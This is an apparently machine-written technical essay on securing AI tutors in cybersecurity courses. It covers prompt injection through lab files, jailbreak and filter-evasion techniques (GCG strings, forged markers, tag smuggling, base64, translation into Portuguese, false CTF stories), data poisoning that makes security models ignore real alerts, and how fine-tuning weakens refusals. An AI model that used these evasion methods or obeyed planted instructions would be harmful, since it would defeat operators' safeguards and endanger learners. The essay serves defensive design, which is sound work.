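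Under the programme's terms, OpenAI lets a customer use the access only for "its own personnel", and it doesn't explain whether a university's enrolled students count. Learners on a public site are clearly external users. Individual applicants must be at least 18, which excludes many school CTF players. Until a provider confirms in writing that students are covered, staff can use their own verified access to build and test exercises but shouldn't connect the learners' assistant to it.

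Verified access also affects privacy. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, while OpenAI handles zero-retention agreements separately. A university considering either scheme has to decide whether it can let the provider keep students' questions and terminal records.

Both companies warn that safeguards may still block legitimate work after approval, so the operator has to test the exact model and access tier before the term starts.

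### Keeping one learner from locking out the class

A class practising attacks will produce a lot of traffic that looks suspicious to a provider. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend access to a model it rates High or Critical for cyber risk if activity passes certain thresholds. The operator's software then gets an error instead of a reply.

OpenAI can suspend the whole organisation if the operator hasn't sent a separate safety identifier for each user. With these identifiers, it can suspend only the learner concerned, after human review and warnings. Its appeal instructions mention a seven-day period, which is long enough to ruin an assignment for several hundred students.

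The identifier is a string that stays the same across a user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but doesn't require it, and suggests hashing the username or email address, which turns it into a fixed string that doesn't show the original. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lists Anthropic and Meta as other providers that can receive one.

A plain hash of an email address gives limited privacy, because anyone with a class list can hash every address on it and look for a match. A random identifier that the platform stores for each learner avoids this and works just as well for the provider. The identifier should stay the same between sessions, or a suspended learner could evade the suspension by logging out.

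### Fine-tuning on security data

One apparent way around these restrictions is to use a model trained on security material. The best evidence on the effects of such training comes from *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), whose dataset contains 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses drawn from standards documents, research papers, vulnerability records, CTF challenges and malicious material such as phishing campaigns. About 35% of the pairs concern malware.

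The researchers trained seven open models on this set for ten passes and attacked each model before and after training. The testing tool DeepEval applied 11 attack techniques, including encodings and multi-turn conversations, to each of 25 kinds of weakness, for 275 attacks in total. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the attacks and GPT-4o judged the results. Scores run from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). The researchers also gave the models CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge.

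| Model | Prompt-injection security score, before → after | CyberMetric, 10,000 questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 → 0.40 | 4.80% → 19.18% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 → 0.25 | 74.82% → 88.89% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 → 0.30 | 54.09% → 66.10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 → 0.35 | 36.00% → 50.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 → 0.15 | 71.25% → 88.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 → 0.25 | 43.28% → 59.79% |
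| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 → 0.20 | 66.10% → 74.82% |

Every model became more knowledgeable but less secure. The paper's headline accuracy of 92.50% is Llama 3.1 8B's score on a short version of CyberMetric, up from 81.25%. That version has only 80 questions, so the gain amounts to nine questions, and the long version is a better guide.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from fine-tuning the model to answer in the expected format, which can raise the score without adding security knowledge. Before training, Phi 3 Mini scored under 5% on four-option questions, where guessing would get about 25%, so the scoring software probably couldn't find its answers.

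The security losses are large enough to take seriously, but ElZemity and colleagues trained the models on a mix of malicious and harmless examples, and they acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the damage came from each. Training a second copy of each model on the harmless examples alone would have helped to separate the two effects. They also used one training recipe throughout, and ten passes through the data is a lot, so less intensive training might do less harm. With only 11 attacks for each kind of weakness, small differences between models mean little.

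### Why the extra training weakens refusals

Near the end of a model's training, developers teach it to refuse, but the effect seems to be shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A model that has learned to open with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse, but fine-tuning on thousands of direct answers teaches it to open with an answer. Another is that refusal depends on a small share of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and further training can accidentally disturb them.

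The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. According to the same paper, fine-tuning on data similar to the safety training data can override the safety training. Security data could be especially damaging because many of its questions closely resemble those the developer taught the model to refuse, but come with full answers.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training examples are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often against Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on school maths problems, sentiment labels or code, and more often still when the researchers added harmful samples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites work in which examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. Walkthroughs of security exercises are full of lists, so training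 on them may carry the same risk. As that paper's title suggests, fine-tuning also makes safety tests less consistent, so an operator shouldn't rely on a single passing result.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. A simple one is to mix some safety examples into the new data. Earlier methods used fixed sets of examples, and *DataRx* (2026) develops a way to choose them instead. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) adjusts how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour, because a weak constraint fails to preserve safety and a strong one stops the model from learning the task. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of safety as forgetting and adapts methods for learning new tasks without losing old ones.

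All three address fine-tuning in general. A security course is a harder case, because standard safety examples would teach the model to refuse exploit requests that the course allows. An operator who tries these methods would need examples that follow the course's own refusal policy and would still have to test the result.

Poisoned training data is a separate danger. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B to investigate security alerts and planted a bias in the data. The models then consistently dismissed genuine alerts from one particular user, although fine-tuning seemed to have improved them. Someone who contributes exercise write-ups to a training set, or the publisher of a ready-made security model, could plant a similar bias.

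For most courses, fine-tuning isn't worth these risks. The operator can instead supply course knowledge by adding relevant teaching material to each request. A platform can also use a commercial model for general and defensive modules and a local open-weight model for exploitation modules, choosing between them based on which exercise its own records show the student is doing. This doubles the testing work, but it avoids both the provider's blocks on exploit exercises and the cost of running everything locally.

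### Leaving secrets out

An assistant can't leak information it never receives, whichever model the operator chooses. For this reason, SENSAI's designers withheld solutions from the tutor, and Tompkins and colleagues add that withholding them encourages students to build a solution together with the tutor. Withholding flags and credentials protects them in the same way, but the protection differs in strength.

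SENSAI's leaks showed that a model may still work out a solution by itself, and newer models can solve much harder problems than SENSAI's GPT-4o. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building, without deliberately including a way in. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

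That model could try things on the network for hours, while a chat assistant usually has to answer from the text it is given. An operator can make solutions harder to derive by giving the assistant no way to run commands. This won't protect a beginners' exercise that the model can solve just by reading it, where only the instruction to give hints keeps it from giving the solution.

A random flag is much safer. A string of 16 random letters and digits has about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, so a model that hasn't seen it has no realistic chance of guessing it. Exercises on encodings and weak encryption are an exception. If the learner's terminal shows a scrambled flag, the model receives the scrambled text with the next question and may decode it. For these exercises, the platform can leave that text out of the terminal feed.

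Credentials should never reach the model or the learner's container. The software that sends requests to the provider needs the API key, so it should run on a separate server that learners can't log in to. Short-lived keys limit the damage if one leaks. Anthropic requires members with Defense Access to replace their keys every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys for this access. Anthropic's misuse report describes an attacker who used one stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut off that access sooner.

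A system prompt that holds no secrets doesn't need to be hidden from learners. Anthropic doesn't count techniques that reveal a system prompt as a security risk and doesn't try to prevent them. An operator should write the prompt assuming that learners will read it.

### How lab files carry instructions

An assistant that reads the learner's terminal and files is exposed to indirect injection. For example, a learner might download a log file from a practice server in which someone has hidden a sentence telling any AI reader to recommend switching off the firewall. When the learner prints the file and asks what the third line means, the model receives the hidden sentence along with the question and may follow it as though the operator or learner had written it.

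A design like SENSAI's sends the terminal history with each new question, so the planted sentence can reach the model repeatedly until it drops out of the history or the learner restarts the exercise.

The person who hid the sentence could be the learner, the exercise's author, a classmate with access to a shared folder, or a stranger whose web page the learner opened. Hostile files are a normal part of a security course, so the platform can't ban them.

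OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its safety overview doesn't report how often injections succeed. Tests on ordinary office or browsing tasks also can't show how well a model resists files that students have built to attack it. Marking untrusted text with delimiters helps the model tell data from instructions, though it may still confuse them. The operator should plan for some injections to succeed and limit what they can do.

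### Permissions that limit the damage

The damage a successful injection can do depends mostly on the assistant's tools, the functions that the model can call through surrounding software. SENSAI only sends text back to the learner. Other assistants may open files or run commands, and each added ability increases the possible damage.

| What the assistant can do | What a planted instruction could cause | How to limit it |
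|---|---|---|
| Write replies | Bad advice or an unwanted solution | Leave secrets out; don't load images or links automatically |
| Read files | Private data in a reply | Allow only files that this learner can already open |
| Run commands | Lost work, or an exercise solved by the assistant | Use a restricted account inside the learner's container |
| Open network connections | Stolen data, or an attack on an outside machine | Allow only the lab machines assigned to this session |
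| Change platform records | Altered grades or permissions | Don't give the assistant this ability |

Images are limited because an assistant can leak data through them even if it has no tools. If the chat window automatically loads an image from an address in the model's reply, that address can contain text from the learner's files, and loading the image sends that text to an outside server.

The assistant should have its own account on the learner's machine, with fewer rights than the learner's. If it had more, a learner could talk it into opening files the learner can't open, including the flag. A separate account also lets staff see in the logs whether the learner or the assistant ran a command. The monitoring software needs wider access than either, so it should run under a third account that takes no instructions from the model.

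Network limits belong outside the model's control. A system prompt that tells the assistant to stay inside the lab is only text, so an injection may override it. A firewall that allows connections only to the session's assigned machines works whatever the model writes. The learner's container needs the same firewall, since a learner may copy a dangerous command from the chat and run it by hand.

Some tools also need a check each time the assistant calls them. OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope, refuse calls outside it, and pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person to approve. It also advises them to keep audit logs and to "fail closed", meaning that nothing runs if the check isn't working.

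On a training platform, asking the learner to confirm a command protects their own files from a planted instruction but does nothing against a learner who planted it. The platform should use its own records to determine whether a target is in scope, and staff should approve any action that could affect other learners.

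## Cleaning and screening prompts and answers

Tight permissions limit what a bad prompt can do, but they don't stop it from reaching the model. Operators therefore add checks on prompts before they reach the model and on answers before they reach the learner.

Maiorano built such a pipeline for his programming tutor. Its four layers don't run in numerical order. Layer 1 compares the prompt with a list of suspicious phrases. Layer 3 wraps the learner's code in markers and checks for attempts to break out of them. The model then writes its answer, and Layer 2 checks the answer's structure. Layer 4 monitors the session for repeated attempts.

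A platform that used all the common checks, including some that Maiorano's pipeline lacks, could run them in this order:

1. convert characters to a standard form and deal with invisible ones
2. limit the length
3. decode encoded text and inspect it
4. compare the text with pattern rules
5. mark off untrusted text
6. score it with a small trained classifier
7. ask a language model to judge it
8. check the answer before showing it

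### From the chat box to the model

Cross-site scripting is an attack in which a website sends its visitors a page containing the attacker's script, and their browsers run it. Suppose a learner doing an exercise on this attack posts a comment containing a short script, but the practice site displays the script as text. She pastes the script into the chat with its script tags, adds a base64 string from the site's cookie, and asks why the script doesn't run. The platform attaches her terminal output, which includes a copy of the page.

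The platform first cleans the characters in the text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has several ways to write text that looks the same. For example, a zero-width space is invisible on the screen but splits a word in two for a program searching for it. Normalisation converts equivalent characters to one form, and a further step removes the invisible ones, so later checks work on roughly the text a person would see.

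Standard normalisation leaves some disguises in place. It doesn't change a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, because the two are different letters. It also keeps accents, which 12% of the Portuguese attacks that got past Maiorano's filter used to hide a word from the rules. A program can strip accents before it compares words, but it should do so in a copy of the text, because accents change the meaning of Portuguese words.

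Security courses have another reason to clean only a copy of the text. Phishers use lookalike letters to imitate web addresses, and the model can't explain to a learner how two addresses differ if cleaning has made them identical. In the version that the model reads, the platform can replace invisible characters with visible labels to reveal them without losing information.

Maiorano's Layer 3 also deals with control characters, which tell a screen or printer what to do. He describes the layer as stripping them, but his pseudo-code blocks any prompt that contains one. Blocking would be a poor choice for an assistant that receives terminal output, because many programs use control characters to colour their text. Stripping has to happen before Layer 1 applies its rules, but Maiorano puts it after. If a learner breaks up a banned phrase with control characters, Layer 1 misses it, and Layer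 3 then restores the phrase and sends it to the model.

Layer 3 also caps the size of code and of text read from images. A cap keeps costs down and makes it harder to bury a request in a very long prompt. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, call this technique context saturation and note that models near the limit of what they can read may fail to block the request. A cap doesn't stop short attacks. Harmless terminal output is often long, so the platform should keep the latest lines and drop the rest instead of rejecting the question. It should trim the output before adding markers, or it may cut off the closing one.

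The platform next decodes anything that looks encoded and runs the remaining checks on the result, but still sends the original to the model. Without this step, a rule that searches for a phrase would miss it in Base64, which writes any data using 64 ordinary characters. The platform needs to limit the number of decoding rounds, because people can encode text repeatedly. The learner's cookie decodes to a username and a session number, with nothing addressed to the assistant, so it passes.

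Decoding misses private ciphers and requests split into fragments for the model to reassemble. Decoding also matters more than it used to, because models that can now read encoded coursework can also read encoded attacks. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tested a base64 version of a strong attack on two early models with about 7 billion parameters each. The attack never worked, probably because the models couldn't read it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 did most language tasks as well on base64 text as on plain text.

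### Rules and markers

Layer 1 consists of 30 regular expressions, which are search patterns that can allow any text between chosen words. Some match English phrases that cancel the tutor's instructions or change its role, some match Portuguese phrases that do the same, and some match requests for solutions. Such rules are fast and easy to explain to a learner, but they catch only the wordings someone anticipated. Thirty-four percent of the Portuguese attack patterns had no matching rule.

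One rule matches messages containing the words "give", "full" and "solution", in that order. Maiorano chose this so that ordinary requests for a hint would pass. But the rule also matches "give me a hint, not the full solution" and misses a request for the whole answer. Another rule matches "you are now" followed by anything. If a platform applied it to terminal output, it would block a learner whose practice server had just displayed "you are now logged in as admin".

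Layer 3 of the platform then marks off untrusted text by putting the learner's code between an opening and a closing tag, so that the model can distinguish it from the operator's instructions. A learner who knows the tags can type the closing tag partway through the code to make the rest look as if the operator wrote it, so Layer 3 checks for this. It also places the code in a Markdown code block, which a learner could close by accident by pasting a write-up that contains its own code blocks.

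Deleting forbidden tags only once can leave new ones behind. If the tag were the word END, a learner could write ENENDD, and removing the END in the middle would leave END. StruQ, which filters text before it reaches the model, therefore repeats its deletions until the text stops changing. It also removes every double hash mark, because attackers could use one to imitate StruQ's own markers. That would damage coursework, since many Markdown headings begin with double hashes.

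Hines and colleagues suggest generating a new random marker for each request. A five-character marker drawn from a set of 30 characters has 30⁵, or 24.3 million, possible values. A learner who has read the whole system prompt still can't guess the next marker, and the platform doesn't have to delete anything.

Even so, a model may treat a marker that only resembles the real one as genuine. Chen and colleagues tested such inexact fakes against models with no special training. The best of them worked in 96% of cases, as often as exact copies.

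Markers also work better for terminal output than for the learner's question. The platform can tell the model never to follow instructions in terminal output, but the question is itself an instruction that the model should usually follow.

### Classifiers and judges

A small trained classifier scores how likely each text is to be an attack. Maiorano compared his pipeline with Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta with about 86 million parameters. Because a classifier learns from examples, it can recognise reworded attacks that no rule covers. But it may miss attacks unlike its examples and flag harmless text that resembles them, such as a learner's question about how prompt injection works.

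Prompt Guard's score is also of little help in deciding whether to allow the cross-site-scripting question, because Prompt Guard looks for attacks on language models and a script tag is an attack on a browser. The operator should test any classifier on real questions from each module before relying on it.

A language model acting as judge can take more into account, because an operator can give it the refusal policy and the current exercise. The operator can then ask it whether the learner is discussing an attack on a website or attempting one on the assistant. A judge takes longer, about 1.5 seconds per prompt in Maiorano's test of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit with GPT-4.1, and every call costs money.

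A judge is also a language model reading hostile text, so a learner can address instructions to it. The platform should mark off the text for the judge just as it does for the assistant, and accept only a fixed set of verdicts. The judge should also receive the earlier messages, because a judge given only the latest prompt can miss a request built up gradually. In a challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues ran, 48 master's students attacked an Italian language model in 1,364 conversations, which averaged 2.95 hostile prompts each.

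### Checking the answer

When Maiorano's tutor creates a new challenge, Layer 2 checks that the output has exactly four fields: a title, a description, code with a bug, and the corrected code. It rejects output with missing fields, extra fields, or the wrong type of data in a field. Fixed fields make it easier for the software to hold back the corrected code, but this check can't be used on free-form chat replies.

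Layer 2 also rejects output containing script tags, embedded frames, event handlers (such as "onclick", which runs code when someone clicks) or certain base64 data. These checks protect the learner's browser, but they would block many good answers on a web security course. As printed, the pattern for event handlers matches "on" followed by more letters and an equals sign, so it also matches "response =", which is common in Python scripts for web exercises.

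The learner in the example needs to know that the practice site converts her angle brackets into codes that a browser displays as text. A clear answer would show her the tags before and after conversion, but Layer 2 would reject it. The chat window can protect her browser without Layer 2's rule by displaying the tags as text, as the practice site does.

It isn't clear how Maiorano tested Layer 2. He reports an average delay of 2.5 milliseconds for the pipeline, which is far too short for a language model to write a reply, so he probably ran the structural checks on something other than real answers.

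Checking the assistant's answers is the best way to catch solution leaks. Most of SENSAI's leaks followed questions that didn't ask for a solution, so even a perfect prompt filter would have let those questions through. A separate checker could compare each reply with the reference solution, which the assistant itself would never see. This would catch close copies but could miss a solution that the model writes differently, encodes, or spreads over several replies. The platform would also have to hold the whole reply until the check finishes, so it couldn't show the text as the model writes it.

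### Disrupting attacks by changing the text

Researchers have also tried to make attacks fail by altering the prompt. Two defences from 2023 responded to jailbreaks in which a computer search finds a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply with a forbidden request. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's internal calculations to choose the string token by token (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a string of only 20 tokens.

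Adversarial strings easily stop working when their text changes, and both paraphrasing and random perturbation exploit this. In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the prompt and the main model answers the new version. SmoothLLM uses random perturbation. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and has the main model answer every copy. A program then checks whether each answer complies with a forbidden request, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

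Neither paraphrasing nor random perturbation suits a security course well. A paraphrase might correct the typo that stopped the learner's script from working, and a random change might add a new one. Perturbation also multiplies the computation by the number of copies. Most importantly, attacks written in fluent language can still work after either.

Spotlighting alters the text more predictably. Hines and colleagues, all at Microsoft, describe three versions, each with a note in the system prompt that explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text:

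- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking also puts a marker throughout the text, for example in place of every space.
- Encoding converts the whole text to a form such as base64.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 artificial documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate from about 60%. In a summarising task, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0%. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo performed ordinary tasks much worse on encoded text, so they recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against using delimiting alone, because an attacker who learns the markers can forge them.

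They also point out weaknesses in the simplest versions. An attack with no spaces would escape datamarking that only replaces spaces, so they suggest placing markers at random points instead. ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places, is a bad choice for encoding because, unlike Base64, it restores the original text when applied twice. An attacker could write the instruction in ROT13, and the defence would turn it back into plain text.

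Spotlighting's designers wanted it to remind the model where each piece of text came from, but it may work for a different reason. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that markers inserted every eight characters worked mostly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction. If so, spotlighting is more like random perturbation than it seems.

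Hines and colleagues warn that datamarking may not suit code. In a language like Python, for example, spaces at the start of a line change what the program does. Markers would also get in the way when a learner needs help counting the exact number of characters that overflow a buffer. Delimiting code with random markers is less effective but leaves the code itself unchanged.

Spotlighting did much worse in later tests. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to complete tasks and encounters planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, did no better against the automated search.

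These results probably apply to delimiting, the version that Hines and colleagues already considered weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes the version supplied with AgentDojo as wrapping each tool's output in a pair of markers. Datamarking and encoding might hold up better, but their low attack success rates were measured with one simple planted instruction, so they are weak evidence of how either would fare against an attacker who adapts.

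### Training the model to tell instructions from data

A model can also learn to ignore instructions in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues call their method StruQ, short for "structured queries". It gives the model the operator's instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, with boundaries made from reserved tokens that software removes from the data. The training set comes from ordinary examples, each containing an instruction, some data and a good answer:

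1. Leave half of the examples unchanged.
2. In a quarter, add an instruction from another example to the end of the data.
3. In the last quarter, add fake markers and a fake answer first, as though the task were finished, and then the other instruction.
4. Train the model to give the original good answer every time.

Examples with no data stay as they are. StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less on versions of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, with little or no loss of quality. GCG still succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral, down from 97% and 99%.

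Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ teaches the model what to say but not what to avoid. Their method pairs each attacked input, x, with a good answer, g, that does the real task and a bad answer, b, that obeys the planted instruction. Software can build these pairs automatically, because the bad answer is simply the correct answer to the example that supplied the planted instruction. Training then minimises

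−log σ(β log[π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)] − β log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result gets smaller as the good answer becomes more likely, and the bad one less likely, than before training. The strongest automated attack succeeded in 1% of cases on Mistral 7B Instruct and 8% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ.

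Those strong figures came from only 208 short texts, mostly with the same planted instruction to print a fixed word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used more varied tasks. On a scale where 1 is complete success for the attack, GCG scored above 0.80 against StruQ on both of the paper's benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them. Attacks adapted to the defences did even better.

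SecAlign also cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2% (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-SecAlign*). The training had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, which in normal use was often the user's request.

The repaired method, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the planted instructions at the start and uses answers the model wrote before the training. The new model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and static attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% for the original model. On a different benchmark, GCG still succeeded in 47.1% of cases. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

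GCG needs access to a model's weights, which a learner doesn't have when the model runs on a provider's servers. But if the model is open-weight, a learner can download it and search for attacks at home. An operator who chooses a local model for privacy therefore also makes this kind of attack possible.

Meta-SecAlign may still be useful on such a platform. Its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions are free to download, so an operator wouldn't have to do the training. It may also be better than the original model at discussing hostile text, which matters when a learner asks what a suspicious file says. When the researchers asked it to reword commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. The method doesn't cover learners who jailbreak the assistant directly, since it assumes that the user is honest.

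Some commercial models have similar training, which gives text from tools less authority than the user's messages. An operator can use this by sending terminal output and files as tool results instead of pasting them into the learner's message. The protection varies by task. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 0.2% of AgentDojo tests but in 52.6% of tests on SEP, a benchmark of simpler text tasks. GPT-4o, which SENSAI uses, followed them in 20.4% of AgentDojo tests and 37.4% of SEP tests. Explaining a pasted file is probably closer to the SEP tasks.

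### When the attack is the lesson

Ordinary blocklists include Base64, script tags and command injection, which the course also teaches. An operator has at least four ways to handle the learner's script.

| Remedy | What happens to her question | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the script | The model can't see what she is asking about | Deleting one tag can join the pieces around it into another |
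| Quote it as inert data | The model sees every character, inside random markers | The model may still follow an instruction in the quoted text |
| Exempt the exercise | The script-tag rule is off while this exercise is open | The rule blocks the same question in a general chat |
| Check only the answer | The question reaches the model unchanged | Every attack reaches the model too, and any tools it has |

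Deleting the script is the worst choice. It removes the subject of the question, so the model may give a confident answer about code it never received. Deletion is also an unreliable defence, for the same reason that removing END once is unreliable.

Quoting fits the lesson best and should be the default for code, files and terminal output. StruQ compares prompt injection with cross-site scripting and command injection, because in each case a system receives commands and data in one string and treats data as a command. The learner's script failed because the practice site keeps the two separate. A browser follows fixed rules and won't run text that the site has properly converted, but a language model may still follow an instruction inside the markers around quoted text.

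Narrow exemptions work well for rules that block lessons along with attacks. The platform should switch off only the rule that blocks the exercise. If it switched off all screening for the web module, a learner could hide an instruction to the assistant in a script comment. Someone also has to update the exemptions as exercises change.

Checking only the answer leaves the question intact, and it is the only one of the four remedies that can catch a solution the model reveals by accident. The check must look for a finished solution to this exercise rather than script tags, or it will repeat Layer 2's mistake. If the assistant can run commands, the check may come too late, because the damage may happen before there is an answer to check.

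For this question, I would quote the script, leave the script-tag rule off and compare the answer with the reference solution, but I am still only guessing that this combination works better than the others. Maiorano's sample of harmless prompts covers tasks like centring text on a page and finding a bug in a loop, so his results can't show how his filter would treat questions about attacks.

### False stories in plain language

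Cleaning changes the form of a prompt, but many jailbreaks depend on its meaning. Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. One is encoding and obfuscation, much of which the early stages of a pipeline can undo. Another includes what they call benign context framing, which would cover the false CTF story that worked on Gemini. A well-written false story contains nothing to decode or normalise, so cleaning does not stop it.

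The same problem affects planted instructions. One that beat prompt sandwiching was worded as a required step before the user's own task. Repeating the task didn't help, because the instruction seemed necessary to complete it. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompt-based defences.

As with claims of authorisation, the platform can check some of a learner's other claims against its own records. For example, a learner might say that an exercise closed yesterday and that staff have released the solution. A judge can't verify this from the text, but the platform has the closing date on record and can give it to the judge along with the question.

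## Setting the filter's strictness

An operator can make most of these filters stricter or more lenient. A classifier like Prompt Guard gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the platform blocks any prompt that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate questions. A language-model judge has no threshold, but the operator can get a similar effect by rewriting its instructions. Each setting has its own bypass rate and false positive rate. Engineers call this pair an operating point.

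To choose a setting, an operator needs both rates for each option, measured on the same prompts. Maiorano's benchmark for his programming tutor provides these measurements.

### Five settings on the same prompts

A language model helped generate the benchmark's prompts, and Maiorano checked the labels by hand. The 369 attack prompts cover his six attack families, and the 111 legitimate ones ask for explanations, hints or help with bugs. He ran all 480 through each filter.

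| Filter | Attacks let through | Bypass rate | Legitimate prompts blocked | FPR | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules alone | 257 | 69.65% | 0 | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| Four-layer pipeline | 171 | 46.34% | 0 | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard | 142 | 38.48% | 4 | 3.60% | 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0 | 0% | 18 | 16.22% | 1.5 s |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 9 | 2.44% | 0 | 0% | 1.7 s |

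The pipeline's other layers caught 86 attacks that the rules missed, without blocking any more legitimate prompts. The balanced version of NeMo caught every attack but blocked about one legitimate prompt in six. A "strict" version gave identical results.

The permissive version of NeMo is easily the most accurate of the five, but Maiorano recommends it only where the budget and the acceptable delay allow. The balanced version cost $12.50 per 1,000 prompts, and one prompt in twenty took more than 4.7 seconds. At that price, checking the 142,526 queries in the SENSAI study would cost about $1,780, close to what SENSAI's own model cost in its first year.

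The delay matters less if the assistant can't run commands. The platform can then start the judge and the assistant at the same time and hold back the reply until the verdict arrives, so the learner waits only for the slower of the two.

### A threshold read off the test set

Maiorano also tried Prompt Guard at 11 thresholds. These six show the pattern:

| Threshold | Bypass rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
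| 0.010 | 36.0% | 3.60% |
| 0.031 (used in the main comparison) | 38.5% | 3.60% |
| 0.050 | 40.7% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 48.0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 56.1% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 65.3% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.05, Prompt Guard blocked no legitimate prompts and let through 40.7% of attacks. His pipeline also blocked no legitimate prompts, but it let through 46.34% of attacks, 21 more than Prompt Guard. He writes that no threshold lets Prompt Guard match the pipeline's results while keeping the delay low. That is true only if Prompt Guard's 74 milliseconds counts as slow, and a learner who waits seconds for a reply wouldn't notice it.

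However, the 0.05 result may be too optimistic. Maiorano chose the 0.031 threshold properly, on a separate set of prompts, aiming for an FPR of at most 1%. On the 480 test prompts, the FPR was 3.60%. The 0.05 threshold looks better only because four legitimate test prompts happened to score between 0.031 and 0.05. Nobody could have known that without seeing the test results, and the next 111 legitimate prompts might include some that score above 0.05.

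*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates injection detectors, has the same problem because it sets each detector's threshold on the harmless texts it also uses for testing. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. The problem is milder for the permissive NeMo result, because that setting was one of only three that Maiorano tried on the test prompts.

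His separate set was also too small for its purpose. It was a fifth of the data, or about 28 legitimate prompts. One wrong block among 28 is an FPR of 3.6%, so a filter could meet a 1% target only by blocking none, and a filter with a true FPR of 10% would still block none about one time in twenty.

### English and Portuguese

The pipeline let through 25.1% of attacks in English and 73.5% in Portuguese. These percentages imply 207 English attacks and 162 Portuguese ones, so the overall rate of 46.34% depends on the mix of languages as well as the filter.

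The gap between English and Portuguese varied by type of attack. Prompts that assigned the tutor a new persona never got through in English but always did in Portuguese. Prompts that cancelled the tutor's instructions got through in 0% of cases in English and 55.6% in Portuguese. Disguised and encoded prompts got through more often in English (60.0%) than in Portuguese (41.7%).

A learner can exploit this gap with a translation tool, and a public platform will have learners who write in languages that no rules cover. A judge seems to handle such languages much better. Balanced NeMo caught all 162 Portuguese attacks. The permissive version missed nine attacks in total, so it missed at most 5.6% of the Portuguese ones.

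The perfect English results for three of the six families may also overstate how well the pipeline works. Maiorano wrote the rules, refined them through repeated testing, and built the bank of personas and scenarios that produced the prompts. Rules and attacks written by the same person tend to use the same phrases. He regenerated the prompts with ten random seeds and the filters kept the same ranking, but this can't detect bias in the bank itself.

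### What happened to the prompts that got through

To find out how many attacks succeeded, Maiorano sent the 171 prompts that got past his pipeline to a GPT-4.1 tutor on Microsoft's Azure service. Azure's own content filter stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. None obtained even part of a solution, so the measured attack success rate was 0%.

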